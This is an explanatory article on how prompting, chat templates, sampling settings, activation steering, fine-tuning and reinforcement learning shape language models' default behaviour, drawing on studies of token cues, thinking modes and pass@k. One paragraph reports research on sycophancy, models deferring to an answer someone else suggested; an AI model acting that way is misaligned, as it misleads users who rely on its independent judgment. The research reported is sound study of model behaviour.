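# Default behaviour in large language models, and how far prompting and fine-tuning can change it

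## What a default is, and what it would mean to leave it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The user types a question, and the model writes the reply that an assistant would plausibly give. When given only a question and the usual settings, each model answers in a characteristic way, called its default behaviour. This includes the typical length and tone of its replies, whether it works through a hard sum or jumps to the answer, and the stock phrases it uses to describe itself. People disagree about how much a model's default behaviour reveals about its abilities. A model that fails at a task by default may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but show it only after a different prompt or further training.

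### From probabilities to text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software then adds that token to the text and runs the model again. A 500-token answer takes 500 draws, so the same question can get different answers, and one early draw can change everything after it.

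Two settings affect the draw, temperature and top-p. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) describes temperature as controlling how random or predictable the output is. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each and rescales, which gives about 78%, 20% and 2%, and near 0 the top token is chosen almost every time. Top-p excludes the least likely tokens. At 0.8, the software keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 80%, which here means the top two.

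### How developers make a model

The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Mid-training follows, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The team added instructions and written-out reasoning to this mix. A further stage on long documents produces the base model, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant.

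Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference tuning shifts probability towards the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

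The Olmo 3 team built assistants with opposite defaults from the same kind of base model. Olmo 3 Think writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly because the team wanted short replies. A default is therefore at least partly a product decision. A third variant, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The base model's training data already included plenty of worked reasoning, so it isn't a clean baseline.

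### What the default depends on

A model's default behaviour depends partly on its weights, which providers sometimes change without changing the model's name. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) cites a measurement in which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 84% on a task and the June version scored 51%.

The format of the input also matters. A post-trained model normally receives a conversation inside a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) separated the template's effect from that of the weights by putting questions that invite self-description to eight pairs of small open models, each a base model and its post-trained sibling. Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 12% of the base models' answers, 36% of the post-trained models' answers to plain text, and 53% of their answers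 with the template, so post-training added 24 percentage points and the template another 17. The template also cut claims of felt experience from 15% to 1%.

Other habits do not come from the chat template. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines the tendency to defer to an answer that someone else has suggested. The study ran each base model inside its post-trained sibling's chat template and each post-trained model without one, and neither change created or removed the tendency.

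The evidence conflicts on whether templates improve accuracy. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that post-trained models are less accurate on mathematics without their template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), however, reports that the template lowered accuracy in all six models tested on 200 mathematics questions, with the same prompt content in both conditions. The two studies used different models and prompts, so both results may well be right. If they are, no single format gives the highest accuracy for every model.

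The system prompt comes next, and is text that the operator of a service places before the user's message. Dingler recounts that in May 2025, one unreviewed edit to the system prompt of xAI's Grok put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations.

Sampling settings can change test scores by as much as a new training method does. Across nine reasoning models, Hochlehnert and colleagues saw accuracy vary by up to 15 percentage points with temperature alone and by up to 8 with top-p alone. Some of that variation is probably noise. One of their tests, the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Changing only the random seed gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Averaging over ten seeds reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. They also found that a tight limit on answer length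 lowers scores, because the model stops before it has finished.

Users of the newest commercial models can no longer change some of these settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, version 1.0 of the company's Python toolkit dropped the temperature and top-p parameters in August 2026. Anthropic also says that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets either parameter to a non-default value. Thinking, the text that a model writes for itself before it answers, is always on in Claude Fable 5.1. It cannot be switched off in Claude Opus 5.5 either, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. These models reason at length by default, which users of 2023 chatbots had to ask for.

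Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a statement about what a model can do is therefore a statement about a configuration. Few published papers describe the configuration well enough for readers to identify it. In the *Frontier Lag* audit, only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

Companies also use "default" to mean the behaviour they intend. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls defaults "overridable starting points" and distinguishes them from hard rules, which no user or developer can override. A model may adjust its tone as a conversation develops, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed. OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully match the document, so a model's actual defaults have to be measured.

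### Ways to change it

Write $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The answer consists of an opening $a$ and a continuation $b$, and Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split the probability accordingly:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = P_\theta(a \mid x) \times P_\theta(b \mid a, x).$$

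Each method of changing behaviour acts on a different part of this. Prompting and prefilling both leave the weights unchanged. In prompting, the user changes $x$ by adding instructions, worked examples or a role. In prefilling, the experimenter fixes $a$ by writing the first words of the answer, and the model continues from there. Two well-chosen opening words bring some base models close to the mathematics scores of their RL-trained counterparts.

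Activation steering also leaves the weights unchanged, but it alters the activations, the long list of numbers that each layer passes on while a model runs. Maczan averaged the activations at a middle layer when a model was disclaiming, subtracted the average when it was not, and used the difference as a direction. Adding twice that direction at every generated token, with no chat template, raised the disclaimer rate from 33% to 53% in Llama 8B and from 52% to 75% in Gemma 9B, almost exactly the rates that the template produces. In Qwen 7B the rate rose from 28% to 50%, above the template's 40%. But at three times the direction 15% of outputs were broken text, and at six times all of them were. A random direction of equal size, which should have had no effect, lowered disclaimers by 25 points in Qwen, and Maczan has no confirmed explanation for this.

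Fine-tuning changes $\theta$ itself, usually with a small set of examples, and the change stays in place for every later prompt.

The remaining option is to spend more computation on each answer, through longer reasoning, repeated attempts or tools. This often helps, but not always. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count identical items in a row and recorded the length beyond which they no longer usually gave the exact count. In 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in that length was zero. Three models did manage much greater lengths on tasks whose running value they could write down, such as following a chain of pointers. Dai and Fan's explanation is that written reasoning works as external memory, but in a row of identical items nothing marks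 the place a note refers to.

### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence "language models are limited to their default process" can mean at least three things: that the default shows everything a model can do, that prompts and light training only select among things the model could already do, or that training adds nothing new.

Models can often do things when prompted that they rarely do by default, so their default output is a poor guide to their abilities. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen models almost empty prompts, without a chat template, and recorded what they wrote about. OpenAI's open models, the GPT-OSS family, wrote about programming and mathematics roughly half the time and about law in fewer than 0.2% of outputs. Yet Kwon and Zou note that these models do not necessarily perform worse than others on law benchmarks.

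Whether a change is only selection is much harder to settle, because the answer depends on what was already in the model. As Wang and colleagues point out, seeing a behaviour after post-training does not establish that the base model lacked it. The phrase "only select" can also understate the effect. If a prompt selects a process that the model almost never follows by default, and that process solves problems the default one doesn't, the practical change may be very large even though the weights contain nothing new.

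Training can clearly add abilities, since pretraining turns random numbers into a model that writes English. The open question is whether a given run of post-training, such as reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, adds abilities or brings out ones the model already has. The answer can differ between runs, and a short fine-tune may select among existing abilities while a long one adds new ones.

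### Four tests for a different mode

Models change their output all the time, and most of the changes are superficial. For a change to count as a substantially different mode of operation, it should do most of the following:

- change the procedure that leads to the answer, and not only the format;
- carry over to tasks it was not aimed at;
- survive prompts that push the other way;
- reach results that the default does not reach with the same number of attempts.

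Asking a model for a table instead of a paragraph changes the format of its answer, while asking it to write out intermediate results changes how it computes the answer. The network performs a fixed amount of computation per token, so written steps give it more passes and earlier results to draw on. By this standard, Maczan's switch between voices is a change of wording, though a large and repeatable one.

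Carry-over can differ between tasks, so it needs checking on several. In the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning method called LIMR raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model from 20.7% to 30.7% on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 edition, the trained model scored 7.8% and the original model 8.7%. LIMR also brought a gain of 12 points on a broader set of 500 competition problems, which suggests that it did more than fit the model to the 2024 test.

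Testing whether a mode resists contrary prompts favours training over prompting almost by construction, because one prompt can usually undo what another sets up. A mode that fails the test is easy to leave, but it may still have differed from the default.

Both models must get the same number of attempts because a model that guesses at random will sometimes be right. If the trained model solves a problem on its first try and the untrained one on its thirtieth, training has made the solution more likely, but the untrained model could already find it.

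### Counting attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so for a single problem, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, its pass@1 is 2%, which looks like failure on most tests. But with the same weights, prompt and settings, its pass@64 is $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or about 73%, and its pass@256 is about 99%.

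Suppose an evaluator gives this model 50 tries. With a 2% success rate, the chance of seeing no correct answer is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. The evaluator would then record that the model cannot solve a problem that it would nearly always solve at least once in 256 attempts. Even one correct answer in 50 leaves the true success rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to about 11%. Over that range, pass@64 rises from 3% to above 99.9%.

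Researchers therefore avoid putting the observed rate straight into the formula, which on average underestimates pass@k, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains. The standard estimate takes $n$ samples, of which $c$ are correct, and asks how often a random subset of $k$ would contain no correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For one success in 50 tries, this gives a pass@10 of 20%, while the simple formula gives 18%. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an unbiased estimate needs at least $k$ samples. The 73% and 99% figures above are therefore projections from an assumed rate, since 50 tries could not have measured them.

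Benchmark scores average pass@k over many problems, and very different models can have the same average at $k=1$. One model might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, while another solves each problem half the time. Both score 50% with one attempt per problem, but with ten attempts the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.9%.

A high pass@k can also come from luck. Blind guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question has a pass@16 of 99%, so a high score is evidence of ability only where a correct answer is hard to hit by chance. A model that succeeds 2% of the time is also of little use to someone who needs one reliable answer and cannot check which of 256 is right. For that person, "rarely does" and "cannot" are nearly equivalent. The difference matters to anyone who can check answers automatically, including every developer who trains with verifiable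 rewards, because training can reinforce a success that turns up once in 50 samples.

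## Two opening words that make a base model reason

In 2022, two research groups found that a prompt alone could make language models better at reasoning problems. Jason Wei and colleagues put a few worked solutions in the prompt, and the model wrote out its own steps in the same way. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues used no examples and instead added the phrase "Let's think step by step". Researchers call both methods chain-of-thought prompting. Neither involves training, so the models could already do better than they did when answering directly.

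Wang and colleagues looked for a much smaller intervention. They did not change the base model's weights and fixed only the first one or two tokens of its answer. Their two main prompts already ask for step-by-step work, so any gain from the opening tokens is in addition to the effect of the 2022 phrase.

### Two kinds of answer in one default

Olmo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, solves about 42% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its accuracy varied widely with how the answer began. In a sample of 2,000 answers, 29% began with a period and a blank line, and 72% of those were correct. Another 56% began with a period and a single line break, and 25% of those were correct.

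Much of the gap comes from the first word the model writes. After the blank line, it nearly always wrote "Okay" and began to reason. After the single line break, the most common first word was "Answer". In one problem, the 834 students who take music make up two-thirds of a school. When the model started with "Answer", it gave the wrong total, 1002, and stopped after five tokens. When it started with "Okay", it wrote 335 tokens and reached the correct total, 1251.

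This pattern might arise because the model writes "Okay" more often on problems it finds easy. But on the 340 problems where both kinds of opening appeared, answers that began with the blank line were correct 47 percentage points more often than the rest. Wang and colleagues then tested the cause directly by prefilling the opening.

### Finding a cue without an answer key

They call such an opening a token cue and found it in two stages. The first is a beam search, which repeatedly extends partial openings by one token and keeps the most probable. They kept 40 at each step, stopped at two tokens, and retained the 20 openings with the highest average probability over 100 training problems.

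The second stage measures how well a model's answers agree. For each opening $c$, the model answered 30 training problems 16 times each. If a fraction $\hat{p}_c(a \mid x)$ of the answers to problem $x$ end in the result $a$, the entropy in bits is

$$H_c(x) = -\sum_a \hat{p}_c(a \mid x)\,\log_2 \hat{p}_c(a \mid x).$$

Entropy ranges from 0 bits, when all sixteen results are identical, to 4 bits, when all sixteen differ. Wang and colleagues chose the opening with the lowest average entropy. For Olmo-3-7B, this was a period and blank line, which form a single token, followed by "Okay". Its entropy was 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 bits with no fixed opening. For Qwen3-14B, a base model from Alibaba, the chosen opening was "Alright" followed by a comma.

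Agreement is only a stand-in for accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong. The opening "Problem" had the fifth-lowest entropy of Olmo's 20 candidates, yet only 6% of the resulting answers were correct. Still, when Wang and colleagues scored 500 openings against the answer key, the chosen cue reached 77.3%, close to the best opening's 78.4%. Pairs of random tokens gave between 27% and 42%, so changing the start of an answer arbitrarily does not help.

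The search can miss good openings that the model is unlikely to write. "Okay" without the blank line raises Olmo's accuracy to 75%, but by default the model would open with it only about once in 77,000 answers.

### What the cue recovers

The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt. GSM8K consists of school word problems, AMC is an American mathematics competition like AIME, and HumanEval tests the ability to write short programs. The "after RL" columns show versions of the same base models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

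| Test | Olmo-3-7B, no cue | With cue | After RL | Qwen3-14B, no cue | With cue | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

On MATH-500, the two fixed tokens do as well as reinforcement learning in both models. On the harder AIME problems, Olmo's score nearly doubles with its cue but stays 12 points below the RL-trained model's. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because each score averages 32 answers per problem. Qwen3-14B shows no such gap, but its RL counterpart was trained for only 300 steps.

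Wang and colleagues selected the cue using mathematics problems, but it can also help with other tasks. With the cue, Olmo's programming score rose by 20 points, though Qwen's fell by 4. The cue also adds to the effect of worked examples. With four solved problems in the prompt, Olmo scored 39% without a cue and 68% with one.

On MATH-500, the cue lets Olmo solve few problems that repeated default attempts don't. Its pass@16 rose only from 94.0% to 95.4%, so the cue mostly makes Olmo more consistent on problems it already solves occasionally. The gain was larger for Qwen3-14B on AIME 2024, where pass@16 rose from 38% to 62%, so the model solved many more problems in the same number of attempts.

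The word's position also matters. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of an answer's first or second paragraph, Olmo scored about 70%. When they inserted it at the start of the third, fourth, fifth or sixth paragraph, Olmo scored between 23% and 30%, below its 38% with no cue in that test. Once the model is well into another kind of answer, the word no longer switches it to reasoning.

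Some models gain little or nothing. None of the tested openings helped Llama-3.1-8B, and they made it slightly worse when the prompt included worked examples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematical text, writes out solutions even without the cue and gained 2 or 3 points. Olmo's post-trained versions already score above 90% on MATH-500, and the cue changed their scores by less than 2 points.

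### More than a longer answer

The cue raised the average length of Olmo's answers from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but three comparisons suggest that the extra computation doesn't account for the whole gain.

- Some openings led to answers about twice as long as the cue's, and these scored below the default.
- When Wang and colleagues cut every answer off at the same length, the cued ones were more accurate at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.
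- Taking the most common result from several default answers does raise accuracy, but Olmo needed nine answers, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match one cued answer.

The opening word changes how the model approaches the problem. With "To" placed after the blank line, the model scored 57%, although its median answer was half as long as the default's. These answers were direct derivations like those in a textbook, and only 5% contained a phrase such as "let me double-check", compared with 97% of the answers that opened with "Okay".

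### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning could raise accuracy by making good openings more likely or by improving what follows them. To find out which, Wang and colleagues trained both models on 7,500 mathematics problems. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, and the update made the answers that scored above the average for their problem more likely.

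They then gave the base model and the trained model identical text and compared their next-token probabilities, $p$ and $q$, at each position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The divergence peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small after that. Over the same training, the probability of the cue rose from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen.

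Small differences could still add up over thousands of tokens, so Wang and colleagues ran a more convincing test. They had one version of Olmo write the opening, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other finish the answer. The base model's score rose from 42% by itself to 78% when it continued the RL-trained model's openings, while the RL-trained model's score fell from 75% by itself to 44% when it continued the base model's openings. On these problems, almost all of the benefit of training came from how the answer began.

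Wang and colleagues also used ten prompts to edit a single matrix in the base model's last layer until the model wrote the cue 95% of the time without prefilling. Its accuracy was then close to the prefilled model's.

The trained habit also depends on the prompt. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo trained by reinforcement learning solved 90% of MATH-500 with the prompt it was trained on. With another prompt that also asked for step-by-step work, it solved 54%, and prefilling the cue raised that to 92%. The model had the ability under both prompts, but training had made it use that ability by default only under the first.

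These results come from fairly small models, with reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. Commercial models go through several stages of post-training, which may add more. Even in the Olmo experiments, the cue explains only part of the gain on AIME. Researchers disagree about whether the rest is new ability, and the dispute is mostly over pass@k.

### Chicken as a reasoning cue

Olmo's training data is public, so Wang and colleagues could look in it for why the cue works. The mid-training mix contains about 149,000 synthetic reasoning traces, which are records of other models working through problems, and 82% of them begin with "Okay".

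To test whether this association matters, they repeated mid-training from the end of pretraining on three versions of a 10-billion-token mix. The first was the original. The second replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. The third made the same change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. Every run used the same data order and random seed. The resulting MATH-500 scores, in percent, are lower than the released model's because mid-training was a tenth as long.

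| Opening after the blank line | Original data | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Question:" also becomes "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed opening | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |

When the original model was asked to factor an algebraic expression and its answer was started with "Chicken", it continued with an invented problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the first edit wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still treated a chicken as a bird in ordinary sentences. After the further edit, "Okay" made the model write a new question instead of solving the one it was given. Wang and colleagues also ran the chicken edit on the full 100-billion-token mix, where "Chicken" reached 77%, compared with 18% for an unedited model at the same stage.

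Scores with no fixed opening also rose, by 9.5 points after the first edit and 12.9 after both. Nobody has established why, but these increases are far too small to explain a rise from 2% to 37%.

The same method works on an instruction. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the mid-training data and then put "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt. Accuracy with that phrase rose from 6% to 17%, close to the 15% with "Think step by step". So a phrase can work as an instruction to reason because of the texts it appeared beside in training, even if its words don't describe a procedure. "Think step by step" still worked after "step by step" was removed from the mid-training data, presumably because the model had already learned the phrase in pretraining.

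The base models in these experiments had been trained on more than ordinary internet text. Olmo's training data included many thousands of worked reasoning traces, most of which began with the word that later served as its cue. The cue therefore selects a way of responding that the model learned in earlier training. A small share of traces is enough to create this effect. In SmolLM3-3B, another open base model, they made up only 0.55% of the tokens in the last training stage, yet replacing their first word with "Chicken" raised accuracy with "Chicken" as the cue from 1% to 12%.

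Mid-training explains only part of the effect. "Okay" already improved Olmo's accuracy at the end of pretraining, and mid-training increased the improvement. "Hmm" opened only 13 of the traces but worked about as well as "Okay" in the retrained models. The models may have learned part of the association from ordinary text in which people think aloud. The data edits cover only Olmo and SmolLM3, so it is an inference that Qwen3-14B's cue has a similar origin.

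### Rebuilding a thinking model from its base

A cue acts once, at the start of an answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea over the whole answer. They studied thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. They tried to reproduce each thinking model's accuracy by combining the kinds of reasoning step its base model can already carry out with a rule for when to use each kind.

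They first sorted the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or backtracking. They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations as combinations of a few recurring components. They then trained a steering vector for each type to push the base model towards that kind of step.

The hybrid runs both models on the same text. Where they predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. Where they disagree, the autoencoder reads the thinking model's activations to decide which type of step is due, the software adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token. Venhoff and colleagues score the hybrid by the share of the gap it closes:

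$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{thinking} - \text{base}}.$$

Qwen2.5-32B scored 61% on MATH-500, its RL-trained version 96% and the hybrid 82%, so the hybrid recovered 60% of the gap. Across four RL-trained models and three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap, with steering on roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. In two of the model pairs, choosing the type of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the learned vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model.

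The method largely fails on distilled models, which learn by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11% for this group, but their detailed results match that figure only if the group includes QwQ-32B, which was trained with both distillation and RL. The average for the four purely distilled models is about 8%, and recovery for the two smallest was essentially zero. Qwen2.5-32B is the base for models of every kind, so it allows a direct comparison. On MATH-500, the hybrid recovered 60% of the gap to its RL-trained version but only 15% of the gap to its distilled one.

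Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may capture poorly what distillation changes. Even among the RL-trained models, the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions recovered only 50% to 60% on the two harder tests.

The title's claim also calls for caution because the thinking model has to run alongside the base model for every token to determine when to steer. The base model could not follow the rule for "when" by itself. Wherever the hybrid does not steer, it writes a token that both models predicted. The experiment is good evidence that a base model can carry out many of the steps under close direction, but weaker evidence that it could organise a long solution alone.

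The distillation result fits well with the chicken experiments. Olmo learned to imitate other models' reasoning during mid-training, before it was called a base model. It therefore already had a reasoning mode for reinforcement learning to select.

### Thinking on and thinking off

Many recent models have two defaults in one set of weights. Users of these hybrid reasoning models can turn thinking on, or turn it off for a quicker answer. In Qwen3, the chat template turns thinking off by putting an empty thinking section at the start of the reply, which prompts the model to go straight to the answer.

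In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 120 competition problems, 16 times each. It solved 18% with thinking switched off and 56% with thinking switched on, and its average answer grew from about 4,300 tokens to 17,800.

Several groups have trained hybrid models further with thinking switched off, hoping to get the accuracy of thinking mode with less computation. Liu and Honavar asked whether this training improves direct answering or reactivates the thinking mode even though it is switched off. They used the difference between the two modes' average activations as a steering direction. Adding a multiple of it to Qwen3-8B without the further training, and with thinking still off, raised accuracy to 45%, compared with 47% for the best trained version. In all three models they tested, steering produced between 92% and 110% of the best gain from training, without changing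 any weights.

They then ran the test in reverse, measuring how far each trained version had moved along the direction and subtracting that amount. The best Qwen3-8B version dropped from 47.2% to 34.9%. The untrained model had scored 17.8%, so the share of the gain that depended on the shift was

$$\frac{47.2 - 34.9}{47.2 - 17.8} \approx 42\%.$$

Of the 15 trained versions they examined, nine had clearly improved and moved towards the thinking mode, and in those nine the share ranged from 42% to 79%. Two others had moved the opposite way and lost accuracy, and undoing their shift raised their scores slightly. Subtracting along a random direction made little difference.

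The subtraction also made the models repeat themselves more, which could by itself have lowered their scores. But 91% of the drop in scores remained when Liu and Honavar counted only answers that ended normally. The improvement that remains after the subtraction isn't necessarily a new skill at answering directly, since removing a single direction may leave part of the thinking mode in place. With thinking off, no trained version scored as high as its own starting model had with thinking on.

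An opening word can also bring back reasoning in a post-trained model with thinking turned off. When Wang and colleagues started Qwen3-14B's answers with "Okay" in this setting, its MATH-500 score rose from 87% to 94% and its answers roughly doubled in length. With thinking on, the word made no difference. Turning thinking off therefore changes a setting in the template, but the model can still reason in the text of its answer.

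## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or makes existing ability more likely

In the token-cue experiments, nearly all of a small model's MATH-500 gain from reinforcement learning came from how its answers began. This fits the view, disputed since early 2025, that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Other researchers think RLVR can enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Both sides rely heavily on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, so much of the dispute depends on whether one success in several hundred attempts shows that a model can solve a problem.

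### From a reward to changed weights

RLVR repeats a short cycle. The training software takes a problem with a known answer and has the model write a group of answers to it, often 8 or 16. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

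$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The result $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The software then adjusts the weights to make tokens in the right answers more likely and tokens in the wrong answers less likely, with a limit on how far one update should move these probabilities. The updated model writes the next group of answers.

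If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time produces at least one success in eight attempts about 15% of the time. At 0.1%, that falls to 0.8%, and at zero the model learns nothing from training on the problem.

This doesn't settle the dispute, because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Training on problems that it sometimes solves could raise its chances of solving one that it has never solved.

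### Base models catch up after many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the central study in this debate, supports the first view. It compared base models with RL-trained versions of the same models on six mathematics tests. The models were mainly Qwen2.5, at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. The largest $k$ was 128 on most tests and 1,024 on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

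With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models. As the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. The same reversal occurred in programming and visual mathematics, although the starting models in those comparisons already had some post-training.

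Yue and colleagues also followed a single training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
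| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the end of training, the model was nearly three times as accurate on a single attempt at a test problem, but it solved about 43 fewer of those problems when given 256 attempts at each. The loss was smaller on the easier MATH-500, where the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 96.2% to 97.2% after 150 steps, then fell to 95.4%.

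Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve, if it pushes the success rates on individual problems towards 0% or 100%. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. If training moves these rates to 100% and zero, average pass@1 (the chance of success in one attempt) rises from 26% to 50%, while average pass@256 (the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts) falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern, with more problems near 100% after training and more at exactly zero.

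The results for individual problems are similar. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model did not.

They concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and these did resemble answers that the base model tends to write. But the test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model.

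A later study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found 29 school word problems from GSM8K that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model's wrong answers came from a single attempt at each problem, with the most probable token chosen at every step. When it was sampled 64 times per problem, it solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5% of its answers were correct. This is good evidence that training made existing ability more likely to show on easy problems, but it provides little evidence about hard ones.

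### What a correct final answer proves

If a model guesses the right answer to a problem 1% of the time, with no valid reasoning, its pass@256 is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. A high pass@256 therefore doesn't show that the model can solve the problem by reasoning.

AIME is especially vulnerable to lucky guesses because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would have a pass@1024 of 64%, which is about 19 of a year's 30 problems on average. A language model that has narrowed an answer down to a few dozen plausible values will do much better than that. A high AIME score at large $k$ is therefore little evidence of reasoning ability until somebody reads the solutions.

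Yue and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning to check whether it was correct. On GSM8K, they checked the questions that each model solved less than 5% of the time. There were 25 such questions for each model. The base model gave at least one answer with correct reasoning on 24 of its questions, and the trained model did so on 23. For AIME 2024, they first had the base model answer without any reasoning and removed the problems it sometimes got right, which left 18 of 30. The curves on those 18 still showed a similar trend. Of the seven hardest problems that the base model solved, five had a valid solution, one did not and one was unclear.

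A model may use a sensible method and still reach the right answer partly by luck. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions as correct, one of which is for a problem about the possessions of 900 residents. In that solution, the model adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates the amount to subtract as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is correct.

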